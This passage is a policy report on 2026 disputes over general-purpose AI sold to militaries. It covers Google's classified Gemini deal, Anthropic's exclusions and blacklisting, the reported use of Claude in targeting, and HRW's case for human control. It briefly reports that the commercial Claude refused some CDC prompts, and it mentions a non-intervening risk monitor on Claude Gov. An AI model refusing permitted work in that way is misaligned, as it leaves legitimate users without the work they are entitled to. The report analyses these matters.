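Google still turned down some military work after the revision. Early in 2026, it was among the successful applicants in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop software that turns spoken commands into instructions for swarms of autonomous drones, but it withdrew on 11 February. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported, based on internal records, that the decision followed an ethics review.

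Two months later Google made a much broader agreement. On 27 April it amended an existing contract so that the Pentagon could use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Tom's Hardware reported three terms that matter here:

- The Pentagon should not use Gemini for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".
- Google has no right to veto "lawful government operational decision-making".
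- Google must help to modify its safety settings and filters if the government asks.

The first term resembles the campaign's demand for meaningful human control, but experts told Nolan that it puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, thought the government could use Gemini for any lawful purpose. He added that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some limits on domestic surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of the contract and other clauses might undermine those limits.

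On 1 May the Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, listed Google among eight companies that would supply AI to its classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists the purposes as combining data, improving situational awareness and helping personnel make decisions. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini were still too slow and too large to run inside a drone. He worried more about the precedent, because he thought the terms would be hard to tighten once more capable systems arrived.

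In the drone contest, Google's reviewers assessed a specific product with an obvious military use, but with Gemini they had to approve a general-purpose model without knowing what the Pentagon would ask it to do. Turner argues that Google cannot weigh benefits against harms under such a contract, because nobody will tell the company when an officer uses Gemini to plan a strike. Managers reassured staff that the Pentagon would get only "API access", which means sending requests to the model through a software interface. Turner suspects that the model runs on isolated military servers, where Google could not read those requests.

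### The April 2026 letter and its outcome

On the day Google signed the agreement, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse it, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Some outlets gave slightly lower counts. The signatories opposed "inhumane or extremely harmful" uses, which they said included lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (Tech Newsday's *Google signs Pentagon AI deal despite internal employee opposition*, 2026). They argued that Google could not monitor its models on isolated networks, so "trust us" would be the only safeguard (The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*).

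The signatories wanted Google to refuse all classified work, which went well beyond the campaign's original demand. This would also have excluded harmless uses, such as translation or logistics, but they reasoned that Google could not tell those uses from the ones they feared. Turner signed, although he did not think this was the right place to draw the line.

Turner had drafted a narrower alternative, a 25-page proposal that would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control but allowed missile defence. A review body would have advised on contracts, and Google would have had to tell its AI staff each year about any cases in which management had overruled it. Turner says that Hassabis sent him to two senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment. This is one participant's account, and Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected the terms, but he thinks Google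 could then have walked away.

Google signed the deal for classified military work at 4 p.m. on the day of the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). By early May about 1,000 people had signed the letter, a quarter of the 2018 total. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the American military and would continue to.

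A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had since weakened technology workers, and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists and the social network where staff could organise. Some staff did not know about the letter or the contract. Google's rivals had also accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing them. Refusal had mainly risked the loss of a contract in 2018, but by 2026 it could have threatened much more of Google's business.

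Employees also lost the weapons clause as a text they could cite. In February 2026, a year after its removal, Turner asked colleagues how to make sure that "our AI Principles hold firm" against pressure from the Pentagon. His message drew more than 125 heart reactions, but he could no longer cite a rule that the contract would break.

René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, resigned in June and said that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, 2026). In August Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had also signed the 2018 pledge, left the company. He told the New York Times that he wanted more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries, and Turner found no public evidence that he left over the contract. Hassabis stepped aside as head of DeepMind the same month, and Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is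 stepping aside* (2026) noted that this came after strong pushback from DeepMind employees.

Two more DeepMind researchers resigned in October. Sofia Liguori, who had joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids, objected to Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little knowledge of them. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese account of the BBC's report (王, 2026), Google replied that it reviewed all its public-sector contracts through a consistent process, which included checking them against its AI principles.

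## Human control over general-purpose AI sold to militaries

A military can use the same general-purpose language model to translate a report or to choose a target. A company that wants to keep its model out of autonomous weapons therefore has to limit what customers may do with it, as well as refusing to build such weapons itself. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, barred the Pentagon from using its technology for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted the company for refusing to lift these restrictions.

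### Anthropic's two exclusions

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship grew. Claude Gov, a version for national security users, reached the Pentagon in March 2025, and that July Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 the policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always contained the two exclusions.

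Only the contract enforced Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon's use of Claude. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt but cannot intervene. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot change or switch off a model that the Pentagon has installed. If an officer broke the terms, the company would probably have to learn of it from a contractor or a journalist.

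In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then traded emails and draft clauses for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

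Amodei's argument about weapons mainly concerned reliability. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that Anthropic knew this from studying how its models fail. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

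Human Rights Watch (HRW) agrees with Anthropic that fully autonomous weapons would be unreliable, but it also objects to them on grounds of human dignity, which would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Anthropic's objection would no longer apply once Claude became reliable enough. Anthropic's exclusion was also narrow, since HRW described it as covering weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. Claude could therefore propose targets for a person to approve.

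### The Pentagon's case against supplier limits

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued a strategy for American "Military AI Dominance", in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

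Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of the deadline President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, though he expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

Besides the insults, both men made a serious argument that officials who answer to voters should decide how a country fights. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeals court. Joel Thayer, a fellow there, said a company may decline the government's business but cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The argument is strongest if a commander might need a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation. Michael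 said Anthropic had proposed something like this in December 2025, when its leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the exclusions.

The argument has less force against a limit both sides know about before they sign. The Pentagon had worked under the two exclusions for months, and had cleared Anthropic for top-secret projects after vetting it for a year and a half. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

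Campaigners agree with the Pentagon that public law should set the limits on military AI. But a contract clause allowing any lawful use rules out only what the law prohibits, and no treaty yet bans autonomous weapons.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. The law at issue in California lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not fit this description. The government's entire reasoning was in a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during combat. The government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, but it still said it could not trust a company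 that had criticised it in the press.

Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. She noted that on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a contract, saying "we are very close here". She also thought Hegseth had contradicted himself, because invoking the Defense Production Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security. Lin struck down the designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude with the exclusions.

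The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson saw "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, with Henderson dissenting. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the risk that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down during an operation.

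That worry has some basis, because training can make a model refuse requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But the two exclusions were contract terms, which could not stop the software from running, and the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

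In March, a group of employees from OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, filed a brief supporting it in a personal capacity. Retired senior military officers, civil liberties groups and technology trade associations also filed in support. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists no brief from HRW that month. People could back Anthropic without sharing its view of autonomous weapons, since much of the case was about whether the government may punish a supplier that criticises it.

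### HRW's response and the January memo

Human Rights Watch responded on 3 March, while governments were meeting in Geneva under the CCW. It took the decision as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards on weapons. It urged the governments to push back and strengthen the draft treaty, and made no demands of Anthropic or its competitors.

It also reported that OpenAI had quickly signed a deal with the Pentagon and accepted "any lawful use". That may leave out part of the agreement, since the legal researcher Charlie Bullock saw apparent limits on domestic surveillance in the portion that OpenAI published. In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater". His company had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his judgement should be given somewhat less weight. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without the full contract.

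HRW made a more doubtful claim that Hegseth's January memo had "apparently removed" a rule that autonomous weapons must leave their operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. That phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. According to the Department of War's summary, the directive requires designers to make such judgement possible and weapons to have performed well under realistic conditions.

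The directive seems to have remained in force after the memo, since Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, still treated it as the Pentagon's policy in a letter to Hegseth on 12 June. HRW was therefore probably wrong about what the memo had done, though it had hedged its claim with "apparently". Later events gave more support to HRW's broader concern. A presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered an update of the directive's procedures, and Gallego asked how Hegseth would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

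The directive's word "appropriate" is vague, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. Legislation would be harder to undo. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would put some of the directive's testing rules into law. The draft does not explain what that judgement involves. But if it passed, the rule would become part of what "lawful use" means in every supplier's contract, including those of companies that never asked for a limit.

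### Claude in the war with Iran

On 28 February, the day after the designation, the United States began an air and missile campaign against Iran. In its June briefing, Human Rights Watch cites reports that American forces used Claude within the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, which grew out of the project Google had left. The combined system reportedly identified priority targets and helped select munitions for them. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026), the military acknowledged using "advanced AI tools" and said humans made the final decisions.

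If that is accurate, the military neither crossed Anthropic's line on autonomous weapons nor used the kind of weapon that the campaign asked companies in 2018 to refuse. Software may have done much of the target selection, but people approved the strikes. HRW gives three reasons why such approval can involve very little judgement.

Armies value AI targeting systems because they turn observations into attacks quickly, but that speed can leave people little time to check targets. HRW cites ASGARD, a British prototype that forces tested in Estonia in 2025. Its promoters said it could cut the time needed to find and strike a target from hours or days to minutes. At the pace reported for Israel's Lavender system, an officer could go through 180 names an hour. The laws of war require attackers to take all feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on the time available. HRW argues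 that an army cannot choose a method that leaves no time for checking and then use the lack of time as an excuse. This argument would not apply to a ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile, because the enemy's attack limits their time.

The remaining time is less useful when the system is opaque. Suppose an officer sees a building at the top of a list. It may be impossible to trace how the model ranked the building, the underlying data may be secret or years out of date, and an error may have occurred when one program passed its results to another. The officer can check whether the strike would be lawful if the list were right, but cannot check the list itself.

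People also tend to trust a machine's answer more than they should, which researchers call automation bias. HRW thinks this is especially dangerous when the screen doesn't show how weak the evidence is. One Israeli officer reportedly said he added nothing to Lavender's output except a stamp of approval.

A model that is too unreliable to fire a weapon may be safe enough to propose targets if the person reviewing its proposals catches the mistakes, but HRW claims that the reviewer often cannot. HRW adds that engineers can test AI systems only partially, through simulations and field trials, and that armies are in practice testing them in combat. If HRW is right, Anthropic's argument from reliability would justify a broader exclusion than the one the company defended.

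The evidence from Iran does not show whether HRW is right about that war. HRW cites senior officials who credited AI with much of the campaign's pace, Pentagon figures showing a surge in the system's use, and critics who blamed some targeting errors and civilian deaths on over-reliance on AI. To judge how much the officers decided, one would need to know how long they spent on each target and how often they rejected the software's proposals. One would also need to compare their mistakes with those of planners working without AI.

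### A moratorium for states, due diligence for companies

In the June briefing, Human Rights Watch joined the campaign's call for a moratorium, under which states would immediately stop using AI of any kind, generative models included, as the basis for targeting decisions. They also want states to disclose at once what part AI plays in their use of force. The moratorium would last until states had made sure of several things:

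- The systems do not use unreliable data or data that someone gathered in violation of people's rights.
- They work at a speed and scale that their users can mentally keep up with.
- Life-and-death decisions are not automated in practice, even if a person formally makes them.
- Users can predict, explain and trace what the systems do.

The moratorium would cover the reported use of Claude in Iran, which Anthropic's exclusion did not. In 2018 the campaign asked companies only to stay out of fully autonomous weapons. It widened its mandate in 2025, and the moratorium would bar a use for which companies now supply AI. The word "basis" would cause disputes. A ranked list of targets is clearly a basis for a decision, but it is less clear whether the moratorium would forbid an officer from choosing a target after reading Claude's summary of a hundred intercepted messages.

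HRW asks less of companies than of states. It expects companies to carry out due diligence under the UN Guiding Principles, but it does not tell them to stop selling AI for targeting. It also holds them partly responsible for the climate in which armies buy AI systems, because suppliers "echo and amplify" the message that armies must adopt AI urgently.

Due diligence is difficult when the customer is secretive. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, so it could not have found out through Claude how officers were choosing targets. A company in that position can question the customer before the sale and ask for a contractual right to reports or audits. If the customer refuses, the company must either trust the customer or turn down the contract. For this reason, the Google employees who wrote to Sundar Pichai in April wanted their company to turn down all classified work. HRW's standard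 is easier for a company to accept, but it gives less guidance about when to refuse a contract.

### The treaty talks in November 2026

The CCW conference in November could have given "lawful use" a stricter meaning by opening negotiations on a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority of states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028, and that a dozen supported a one-year deadline. But the conference decides by consensus, so Russia and the United States could weaken the text.

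Supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions during the final night. By about two in the morning, the draft had dropped the commitment to a binding text, and states would only "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to that wording too. By half past three, the prohibitions were gone and states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which the expert group now has two years to do. Nicole van Rooijen, the campaign's executive director, said the delay put civilians at risk because armies were already using the technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle".

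A treaty from these talks might not have covered that use. The CCW group discusses autonomous weapons, while HRW wrote its June briefing on decision support for separate UN exchanges on military AI, which the General Assembly had set up. Løvold concluded that states wanting binding rules on AI weapons would have to seek them outside the CCW. Russia and the United States could not veto a treaty negotiated outside the CCW, but they could decline to join it. If the United States stayed out, American suppliers would still be selling to a government that the treaty did not bind.
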